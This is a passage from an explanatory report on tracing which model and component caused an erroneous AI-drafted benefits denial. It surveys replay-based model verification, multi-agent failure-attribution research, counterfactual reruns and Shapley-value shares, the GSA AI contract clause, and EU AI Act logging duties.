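Because of this variation, it is better to measure how closely a text fits a model than to require an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a shared random seed. As in TOPLOC, the checker feeds the original request and reply into a trusted copy of the model, but then works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position with the same seed. The copy always works from the original text, so one different token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

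With the correct model and settings, more than 98% of tokens matched, so an 800-token benefits letter could have up to about 16 mismatches without cause for concern. When the provider used a 4-bit version instead, the method could distinguish it almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Unlike TOPLOC's activation fingerprints, the method needs only the seed as extra data from the supplier, and it also checks how the tokens were chosen. Karvonen and colleagues dispute TOPLOC's reported ability to detect compression, saying that its single threshold is too coarse.

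Different hardware makes the comparison less precise. For one Qwen model, the normal differences between two types of graphics chip made a small change in temperature hard to detect. The checker also needs the weights, so a closed model's supplier would have to cooperate.

An agency that can only resend its request gets less information:

| Result of the replay | What it suggests | Other possible explanations |
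|---|---|---|
| A long letter matches word for word | This snapshot very probably wrote it | A nearly identical snapshot, or a stored copy of the original reply |
| The letters begin the same way and then differ | The same model could have written both | A related model, or standard opening phrases |
| The letters differ from the start | Weak evidence for a different model | Chance, changed prompts or filters, or different serving software |
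| A one-word verdict matches | Almost nothing | Many models would give the same verdict |

A match is therefore more informative than a mismatch if the text is long and distinctive. A match also suggests that the saved prompt and settings are correct, since different ones would probably have produced a different letter.

Even a repair can cause a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. If someone replayed a request from that period on the repaired service, the same weights could easily give a different answer.

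An investigator can learn more from mismatches by comparing candidate models. The office could run the June 9 request 50 times on each model that is still available and see which set of letters most resembles the original. If the small model's March 3 snapshot repeats an unusual phrase from the original in 40 of its letters and the large model never uses it, that is useful evidence that the snapshot wrote the original. The comparison must use the saved extracted text, including "able to stand".

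The June 9 trace records a temperature of 0.2 but no random seed, so the office couldn't use the seed-based check even if the supplier cooperated. Where a supplier lets customers set the seed, recording it would remove that obstacle for future claims. Setting the temperature to zero would make the seed unnecessary, though the letters could still vary between runs.

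## When several models contributed, which one caused the error?

Even a complete trace of the June 9 denial, with proof of which model ran at each step, leaves four possible causes: the extraction model that misread the scan, the small model that drafted the denial, the filter model that passed the draft, and the caseworker who signed it. Investigators can search the trace for the mistake that decided the outcome, rerun the claim with one component changed, or use a formula to divide responsibility among the components.

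### Reading the trace for the decisive error

Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. By this rule, the extraction model caused the denial if a correct transcript would have led to an approval.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a later component if that component had the job of catching the mistake and missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then. The filter model worked from the draft alone, so catching a misread scan may not have been its job. The caseworker had the scans in the claim file, and so would be the most likely choice. Two investigators using different rules could therefore agree on every fact in the trace and still name different causes.

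Experts disagree about which steps contributed to a failure even when they follow the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs of systems with several AI agents. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The specialists had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web or write code first.

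According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), reading a trace also can't separate a cause of failures from something that merely accompanies them. The paper cites MAST, a catalog of ways multi-agent systems fail, whose developers found that missed checks were also frequent in successful runs. The benefits office's filter may likewise overlook mistakes in many claims that are still decided correctly.

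### How often models find the right step

The specialists needed about half an hour to read the trace of each longer run, so researchers have tried giving the work to models. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Expert annotators labeled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The shorter runs come from automatically generated teams of agents and average 9 steps, while the longer ones come from hand-built systems and average 29.

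*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the benchmark's original tests found the right step in only 25.5% of the shorter runs and 8.8% of the longer ones. Naming the agent is easier. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often identified the right agent but the wrong step.

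*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do much better, even with simple prompts. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents. The first maps which steps in the trace reused earlier work, and the second follows those links backward from the visible failure, checking each against the log. Deng and colleagues also trace whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected a mistake.

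| Method | Model | Test runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, shorter | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, longer | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Map of influences (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, shorter | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Map of influences (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, longer | 63.8% | 29.3% |
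| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Differences of a few points mean little. When Bakish and colleagues gave Opus 5 simple prompts, it found the right step in only 22% to 26% of the longer runs, compared with 35.7% for Zheng and colleagues. The much higher score in the last row comes from an easier test. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs exactly and then injected errors, producing 12,326 failures with known causes. Those runs average fewer than eight steps. On the natural failures in Who&When, even DeFA misses the step almost half the time.

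Some high scores also reflect where the labels fall. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, along with several published benchmarks. On their test data, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the customer-service failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up, and omissions are by convention labeled near the end. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. In the benefits case, the rule would always blame the caseworker, because the caseworker acts last.

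Errors are even harder to trace in very long logs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.61 after further prompts told it to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined. On short logs, where little remained to find, the extra prompts often pushed models toward a wrong answer. The June 9 trace has only seven spans, so repeatedly asking a model to reconsider it could make a wrong answer more likely.

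### Rerunning the claim with one component changed

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. Investigators restore the conditions just before a step, change only that step, and let the rest of the system continue. Because models' answers can vary from run to run, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) repeats each version many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

Suppose the supplier still serves the small model's March 3 snapshot. The office gives it the extraction model's saved text, including "able to stand", and runs the remaining software steps 20 times. It then corrects that phrase and runs them another 20 times, with the same instructions, manual pages and filter. The results are invented:

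| Text given to the small model | Denials | Approvals | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "able to stand" | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Corrected, "unable to stand" | 5 | 15 | 25% |

The difference is 0.45. An approximate 95% interval for it is

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 0.45 ± 0.28

or roughly 0.17 to 0.73. The interval excludes zero, so the misreading very probably raised the chance of a denial, but 20 runs of each version leave the size of the effect uncertain.

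The office needs the 20 unchanged runs as well as the corrected ones. Without them, it would be comparing the corrected runs' 25% denial rate with a single letter chosen because it was a denial. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses unchanged reruns as a placebo in its study of 62 failures by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer. A model reads each failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. The score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate after a replay of its original action.

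The placebo, restarting an agent at a random step with nothing changed, led to success 27.7% of the time. After subtracting such recoveries, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most of the 13 models, by 51.3 points, though the test was too small to separate it reliably from the others. For five of the failures, no model's correction worked. A correction can also succeed at a step other than the original mistake, since a later action may undo the damage.

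The office could test the router in the same way, by restoring the old cost setting so that the claim goes to the large model. If denials fell from 14 in 20 runs to 9 in 20, the difference would be 0.25, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.55. Because that interval includes zero, the office couldn't tell whether the cost setting had mattered. Narrowing it to 0.10 either side would take about 180 runs of each version and cost less than $10 in fees for the two models.

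A replay can also restore the wrong conditions without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. The saved states had omitted the position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. In the benefits case, all 40 runs could share a similar fault, such as a manual page that has changed since June 9. Comparing the reruns with one another wouldn't reveal it, so the office should check each restored input against the hashes in the trace.

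### What the replay supports about the June 9 denial

The difference of 0.45 is an average over repeated runs of this claim. The claimant received only one letter, and the misreading may or may not have changed that letter.

The two denial rates limit the range of possible values for the chance that the misreading made the difference on June 9. Out of 100 runs with each text, about 70 would end in denial with the original and about 25 with the corrected version. At most 25 of the 70 denials would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 45 depended on the misreading. This puts the chance at 45/70, or about 64%, at minimum, and it could be as high as 100%. If correcting the text could never turn an approval into a denial, the chance would equal that minimum.

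These limits hold only if the measured rates are exact. If the true rates were 56% and 39%, a difference still inside the interval, the minimum would fall to about 30%. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but the minimum and maximum would still differ.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction. They say that a claim about how often something happens needs repeated runs, while a claim about one particular run needs an exact replay with every random choice the same. They warn that an exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. The June 9 trace contains no random seed, so the office can say that the misreading greatly increased the risk of a denial and probably caused this one, but not that a correct transcript would certainly have led to an approval. Whether "probably" is enough for a court is a legal question.

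The claimant doesn't have to wait for an answer. The office can reassess the claim from the correct text whatever caused the first result.

### Sharing responsibility among components

Replay can make several components look fully responsible at once. Suppose the office also tries a better filter, one that compares each draft with the scans, and runs every combination:

| Extracted text | Filter | Denial rate |
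|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 70% |
| Corrected | Original | 25% |
| Original | Better | 30% |
| Corrected | Better | 20% |

Correcting the text alone removes 45 points and improving the filter alone removes 40, but making both changes removes only 50. The separate results add up to 85 because both include the many denials that either change would have prevented.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids double counting. It starts with every component corrected and puts the originals back one at a time. A component's share is the amount by which its return raises the denial rate, averaged over every possible order. For component i, the formula is

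φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, S is a group of originals already back in place, and v(S) is the denial rate with that group in place. The sum covers every group that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

If the original extraction is restored first, the denial rate rises from 20% to 30%, an increase of 10 points. If it is restored after the original filter, the rate rises from 25% to 70%, an increase of 45 points. The extraction's share is the average of the two, 27.5 points. The filter's two increases are 5 and 40 points, so its share is 22.5 points. The two shares add up to the 50 points to be explained.

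*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to credit models that work together, notes that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable models get equal shares.
- A model that never changes an outcome gets nothing.
- Shares add when separate results are combined into one.

A share can also be negative. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides credit for success, so a negative value there marks an agent that makes the system worse. The formula here divides responsibility for denials, so a negative value would mark a component that prevents them.

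The number of combinations doubles with each added component. The extraction model, router, small model and filter have 16 combinations. Running each combination 20 times, one run after another at about a minute per run, would take less than six hours. Ten components would have 1,024 combinations and take about two weeks. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls exact credit for every agent "computationally intractable" and instead measures the effect of removing one agent at a time. This method can bring back the double counting.

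Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. In a simulated system where two steps had to go wrong together, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing. The correct total was 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulated systems with a known cause, so its accuracy on a real government system is unproven.

The shares also depend on what the office substitutes for each original. If the better filter didn't exist in June, the 22.5 points measure what a new filter could prevent now and would be a poor basis for blaming the company that supplied the old one.

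### When the fault lies between two models

Sometimes no model is defective and the fault is in how the models exchange information. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), evidence from MAST, which covers more than 1,600 traces, shows that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. Raj and colleagues therefore label both the interaction between two components where a failure arose and the side at fault.

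Suppose the extraction model had marked "able" as hard to read, but the gateway passed on only the plain text. The small model would then receive the word with no sign that it was doubtful. Replacing the extraction model might prevent the denial, and so might replacing the small model with one that detects contradictions elsewhere in the file. Either test would appear to identify a faulty model, although the simplest repair would be to pass the warning on. The office can test the connection as a separate component by rerunning the claim with the warning included.

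Investigators can see the lost warning only if they have a record of what each model received as well as what it produced. Chen and colleagues judged that output-only logs contained too little information for reliable attribution in at least 21% of the Who&When failures. On their own set of 220 failures, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised step accuracy from about 17% to 30%. Letting the investigating model rerun parts of the system raised it to 33%.

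### The caseworker's share

The replays above stop at the draft, but a caseworker approved it unchanged before the claimant received the letter. The records don't show how carefully the caseworker checked the draft, since they could have worked on other claims during the 44 minutes before signing.

People sometimes accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. A high approval rate doesn't prove this happened. If caseworkers signed 950 of June's 1,000 drafts unchanged, they may have checked poorly, or the drafts may have been good.

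The office could test this by adding drafts with known errors to other caseworkers' normal work, with a safeguard to stop the letters from going out. Asking the original caseworker to review the claim again wouldn't settle it, because that caseworker now knows about the error. Suppose the other caseworkers catch 12 of 40 such errors, or 30%. If they would catch the June 9 error at the same rate, review would reduce the 70% chance of a denial to 49%. If the office then changed the screen to show the relevant line of the scan beside the draft, and caseworkers caught 24 of 40, the chance would fall to 28%. Much of the caseworker's apparent share of the error would then belong to whoever designed the screen.

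Investigators also have the advantage of hindsight. Canale and Soulis gave four models the investigator's task and a task like the caseworker's. As investigators, the models saw the whole run and knew it had failed, but as supervisors they saw each irreversible action just before it happened and didn't know how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points as an investigator but only 30.6 as a supervisor. The other three showed no significant gap, and people may perform differently from models. Still, the investigator knows from the start that the letter contains a mistake, while the caseworker had forty pages of scans and no warning that one word was wrong.

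## What must suppliers tell a US agency about the models they use?

The benefits office would need its suppliers' records to run replays, and its contract determines whether it can demand them. For agencies that buy through GSA, the main text is now GSAR 552.239-7001, an AI clause in GSA's own acquisition regulation. GSA drafted it in March 2026, revised it in June and put it into effect on October 19. The March draft required suppliers to disclose their systems' routing decisions and the reasons for them. According to Zava's (2026) blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the final text requires suppliers only to summarize routing decisions, and only to the extent that their systems make and record them.

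### Three versions of one clause

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA wanted to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order common products and services. GSA (2026) told suppliers that it would consider their comments but not formally respond. The June draft was narrower, applying to large language models (LLMs), which write text. It drew more than 75 comments.

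GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could also add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation. GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the earlier text.

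| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Those in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other companies affected | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | LLM developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
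| Contractor's duty toward them | Answer for their compliance | Exercise due diligence | Use "best efforts" to vet them |

The June column draws on Will and on *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the final scope includes chatbots, agents and document tools with an LLM inside.

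The final clause does not apply to a contract if the contractor uses LLMs only in its internal systems. It therefore would not normally cover a programmer's use of a coding model, which contractors had to look for when the Pentagon removed Claude.

The narrowing from AI to LLMs could also affect the benefits case. The extraction model may be ordinary text-recognition software, and the router may be a small classifier that doesn't generate text. The whole system would still be covered because an LLM drafts the letters, but the integrator could argue that some duties apply only to the drafting models.

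### What happened to the routing duty

Under the March draft, contractors had 30 days after winning a contract to disclose "all AI systems" used in performing it. That would have been a useful start, but one AI system can contain several models. An integrator could arguably have listed one "claims-drafting assistant" without naming the five models and the router inside it. The draft also didn't require contractors to disclose versions. Neither Will nor Zava mentions this list in describing the final clause. GSA may still have kept it, so an agency that wants a list should check its own contract and ask for one if necessary.

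The March text had a separate paragraph on routing. It required any system that used "intermediary processing such as reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes" to summarize the steps between input and output. The summary had to include "Model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", along with the sources the system retrieved and relevant excerpts from them. This requirement would have applied to the benefits system because it retrieves pages from the manual.

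According to Zava, the corresponding paragraph in the final clause, paragraph (f), covers agentic systems. It requires the contractor to make available, through a documented API, a summary of recorded intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and human reviewers' access. Zava doesn't mention a rationale for each routing decision.

The most important condition here is that suppliers must summarize only the decisions their systems record. Suppose two integrators run identical routers, but only one saves the score and threshold for each claim. That integrator would have to summarize its routing records, while the other could reply that it had none, so an integrator might save itself work by logging less.

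Another part of the paragraph may limit this problem. If a system lacks a required capability when the government awards the contract, the contractor can develop it on a best-effort basis and provide an interim substitute. An agency could argue that recording routes is such a capability. The integrator could answer that the clause requires only a summary of whatever the system records. An agency can avoid this argument if its order lists the fields it wants, such as the requested model, the answering model, the score and the threshold.

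| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems | Within 30 days of award | Not mentioned by Will or Zava |
| Routing | Each decision, with its rationale | A summary of decisions that the system makes and records |
| Other intermediate steps | Summarized actions, decision points and retrieval sources | A summary of recorded actions and retrieval sources |
| Harmful changes | Notice within 7 days of identifying them | Notice within 7 days of identifying them |
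| Access to a successor model | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | The same periods, with a looser rule if another company retires the model |
| Processing records | Tools for detailed records of all processing of government data | An administrative audit trail through the API |

The final text also includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This warning is sensible because, while a log can establish that the router compared 0.05 with 0.07, a model's written explanation of its denial may not describe the calculation that led to the denial.

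### Notice when a model changes

If a material change increases bias, weakens safeguards, or reduces accuracy or capability, the supplier must report it within seven calendar days after the contractor identifies it. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harm found.

In the benefits case, the small model's alias moved to a new snapshot at the end of June 15. If the office's contract had included the final clause, the seven-day rule would not have required the integrator to report the move unless it found a loss of quality. If it found on June 23 that the new snapshot misjudged back injuries, it would have had until June 30 to tell the office. The small model handled about 23 claims a day, so the faulty snapshot could have drafted roughly 163 more in that week. By the deadline, it would have drafted all 350 claims that the office might later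 have to reopen.

The rules on successor models would come closer to making the switch identifiable. Before replacing a model in use, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency test the old and new versions side by side. A move from one snapshot to another could count as a minor version, with a 15-day test. But cloud company A controls the alias, and the integrator can't arrange a test if it doesn't know about the change.

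When another company controls a model's retirement, the contractor must notify the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic's announcement on September 30, 2026, that a Sonnet 4.5 snapshot would retire on November 30. A contractor under this rule would have had until October 7 to pass the notice on, giving the agency at least 54 days' notice.

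An agency in Azure Government could have less time. It gets about a month with a replacement model, which would just cover the clause's test period for a major version. If the new model failed on the last day, the agency would have no time to find another.

The March draft also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a service provider. If the benefits integrator had planned to send its fallback traffic to a new cloud company, the office would have known in advance. This notice helps with attribution even if the new model performs well, because investigators can search that provider's records later.

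### Why suppliers objected

Contractors' most plausible complaint was about having to make other companies comply. An integrator buying access to a popular model is often a small customer of a very large supplier, and may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. BSA, a software industry group, argued that LLM service providers would probably be unable to comply. It wanted the clause limited to LLM developers, with an exception for providers that build and run custom systems for the government. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews took a different view, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship."

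PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties on developers of open-weight models "unworkable". An integrator can download such a model without dealing with the company that trained it, so there may be nobody to sign a contract. In a partial concession, GSA exempted contractors from passing the rules on foreign control down to developers of open-source components, including fully open models, whose code and data are public as well as their weights. The exemption doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public.

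The objection about other companies is weaker for routing. In the benefits case, the integrator runs the gateway and the router, so it can record the score, the threshold, the requested model name and the model name in the reply without anyone's permission. It needs cloud company A to confirm that the name in the reply is true, and it needs the developer for information about the model's training or lineage. A clause could reasonably require the full gateway records but only best efforts to obtain the other information.

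Suppliers also wanted to protect trade secrets. The March draft let agencies request existing documents about a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", under confidentiality protections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft added an exception for trade secrets.

An integrator could probably use such an exception to withhold its router's scoring formula. It would have a weaker case for withholding a single score, which reveals very little about the formula. The threshold of 0.07 is more sensitive. The large model cost 3.5 cents more per claim than the small one, so anyone who knew the prices could divide 0.07 by 3.5 and learn that the integrator required 0.02 more predicted quality for each additional cent. A competitor might find that number useful, but the office needs it to judge whether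 saving money affected the denial. Confidential disclosure to the agency would serve both interests better than a refusal.

Cost was another complaint, and PSC asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden. The final clause lightens that burden somewhat by leaving out tools that contractors use only internally. Collecting documents from many suppliers could still be expensive, but keeping routing records shouldn't be, since they need very little storage.

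Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). A GSA spokesperson said the agency was using comments to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause commercially workable. The article also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the final version a "significant improvement" and a stronger basis for protecting government data.

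An analysis in Lawfare of how the proposed clause would work in practice made part of the case for stronger terms. Contractors would decide for themselves which information counted as government data, without having to record those decisions. The government could request existing documents, but "no one requests what they do not know happened". The same reasoning applies to routing, since an office that doesn't know about a fallback won't ask for its record. A right to see records is also little use if the contractor never made them.

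### The White House memoranda

GSA wrote its clause partly to carry out instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). None of the three relevant OMB memoranda requires a supplier to identify the snapshot that produced a particular output.

M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. It requires an annual inventory of AI uses and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about benefits. The inventory describes uses, so an entry for the benefits system could be accurate without naming every model in it. The March GSA draft would have helped agencies complete the impact assessment by letting them request any information required for it.

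M-25-22, issued the same day, covers buying AI. It directs agencies to favor American products and to seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features or components. That notice could reveal a new model, though a supplier might not consider a new snapshot behind an old alias to be a new component. GSA's March draft went beyond this preference for American products and banned foreign AI systems and components. A contractor can't follow such a ban without knowing where its models came from, so the ban would have indirectly required contractors to trace their models' lineage.

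M-26-04 (December 2025) applies to LLMs and implements an executive order on "unbiased AI principles". It calls for agencies to obtain model, system or data cards, among other documents. A model card usually identifies a release, but the same card may cover several later snapshots. Under the executive order, a system prompt counts as one form of disclosure, and OMB is to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. DOE's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passes the memorandum's requirements on to the department's contracting officers.

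GSA removed most of the language about unbiased AI from the final clause, but suppliers must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. An office investigating a denial could use these to learn what a model release was designed to do, but not to establish that the release was running on June 9.

Defense contracts can include the supply-chain clause that the Pentagon used against Claude. The clause requires contractors to search for a named, banned product and report it, which is narrower than identifying every model they use. A contractor could comply with a ban on one company's models without knowing which of the other models it uses wrote a given report.

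The GSA clause also gives little information to outsiders affected by an agency's own use of AI. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. If an agency used a model to score proposals, the clause might help the agency learn which model it was, but it wouldn't give a losing bidder the right to find out.

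### What could the benefits office demand?

Suppose the benefits office had bought its system through GSA with the final clause in the contract, and that the integrator kept the full trace of the June 9 denial. Judging by Zava's description, the office's position would be roughly this:

| Fact about the claim | Who holds it | Could the office demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| The router chose "small" | Integrator | Yes, because the gateway recorded the decision |
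| The score was 0.05 and the threshold 0.07 | Integrator | Probably, although a summary might omit them |
| The reply named small-2026-03-03 | Integrator | Probably, as part of the routing record |
| Which manual pages the model received | Integrator | Yes, as retrieval sources |
| The extracted text contained "able to stand" | Integrator | Probably, as the office's own data |
| A manager had raised the cost setting | Integrator | Unclear, because this happened before the claim arrived |
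| The hash and parent of the small model | Developer | No clear right |
| Proof that cloud company A ran the named snapshot | Cloud company A | No clear right |

The office would send every demand to the integrator, the only company in this chain it has a contract with. The integrator would have to pass the clause down to cloud company A, which processes the claims. The small model's developer doesn't meet the final clause's definition of a subcontractor if it licensed the model to the cloud company and never handles government data. The June draft, by contrast, applied to LLM developers by name. Nvidia's principle that duties should apply to the companies that handle the data is reasonable for privacy, but it leaves out the company that knows most about the model's identity and lineage.

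The extracted text has a different legal basis from the routing record. In the March draft, government data included everything the system generated under the contract, so the office would have owned the transcript with the misread word. The draft also counted logs and metadata as government data, but not technical data with no government content, such as token counts. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information", and an integrator might put the name of the model that answered in that category.

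The office could reply that the name is part of the "government usage context". The final clause defines this as a record that exists because the government used the LLM and that reveals, or supports a material inference about, how the government works. A single model name reveals very little, but a month of routing records might reveal a good deal, since Chen's study found that a router's choices can reveal what people ask about. The office might therefore have a stronger case for getting the routing records for all 1,000 claims than for getting only the record it needs.

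Paragraph (j) partly addresses the last row of the table. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users receive it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The office could use this right to run regular statistical audits to detect a changed model, although these would rarely show which model made a particular decision.

When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights, backups and caches, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' medical records, but it could also destroy the extracted text and parts of the trace. If the integrator had fine-tuned the extraction model for this office, version 2.1 could be deleted too, and the office would then be unable to rerun the scans through it.

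Federal and state laws may separately require the office to keep some of these records. Even so, the office should export the trace and tell the integrator in writing to preserve version 2.1 as long as any claim handled by the model can still be challenged.

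## Which laws require governments to keep records of what an AI system did?

A contract can give an agency the right to see a supplier's records, but a law may be needed to make someone create and keep them. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom expressly requires a record of the model, version and routing path behind each decision. The EU's AI Act has the broadest logging duty, but that duty doesn't apply yet. A Canadian questionnaire comes closest to requiring a record of the version.

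### What must an EU log contain?

The AI Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for" automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. Its logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, by recording events relevant to:

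- situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- monitoring by the provider, the organization that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name;
- monitoring by the deployer, the organization that uses it.

Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has specific requirements for what the log must contain. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't have to identify the model, so a police force could switch face-recognition models in March and keep a fully compliant log that doesn't show which one made a match in April.

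In its guide to record-keeping, the AAI Institute also finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. It suggests giving a unique identifier to each dataset and to each run that produces a model. These identifiers would help trace how a model was made, but not which model handled a claim.

Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The benefits integrator could write in that assessment that the small model's alias will move to a new snapshot from time to time and that the router will choose among three models. Neither event would then be a substantial modification. That would weaken a claimant's argument that Article 12 implies a record of the version because a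 new snapshot might be a substantial modification.

The lawyer has a better argument under the monitoring duties, because an integrator can hardly tell whether a new snapshot misjudges back injuries without knowing which results that snapshot produced. The integrator could reply that monthly error rates for each model are enough for monitoring, and those rates wouldn't show which model produced a particular denial.

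The logging rules might not apply to the extraction model. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. If the office had bought the extraction model as a separate product, the supplier could claim this exemption, even though the model misread the doctor's note. The argument is weaker when the model is one component of a system that assesses claims.

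### Who has to keep the logs?

*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change either period.

In the benefits case, the integrator is probably the provider and the office is probably the deployer. But an office that commissioned the system as its own might have both sets of duties, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

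Cloud company A holds the record of which snapshot it served, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the benefits system, so the six-month minimum doesn't apply to its logs. It might delete them after a month.

The European Commission's *Article 25* partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amended article also expressly includes suppliers of AI models.

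This duty is only as specific as the rest of the Act. If the integrator wants every reply to name the dated snapshot, cloud company A could answer that Article 12 doesn't require the name, so the integrator doesn't need it to comply. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest models, may publish voluntary contract terms and could settle the point by including the snapshot's name in them.

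Trade secrets are a weak reason for refusing. Article 25's trade-secret protection covers its second and third paragraphs, not the fourth, which requires the written agreement. Other trade-secret law still applies, but a snapshot's name is rarely secret.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If open-document-reader 1.0 is a specialized model for reading scans, its developer would have no obligations to the integrator under this rule.

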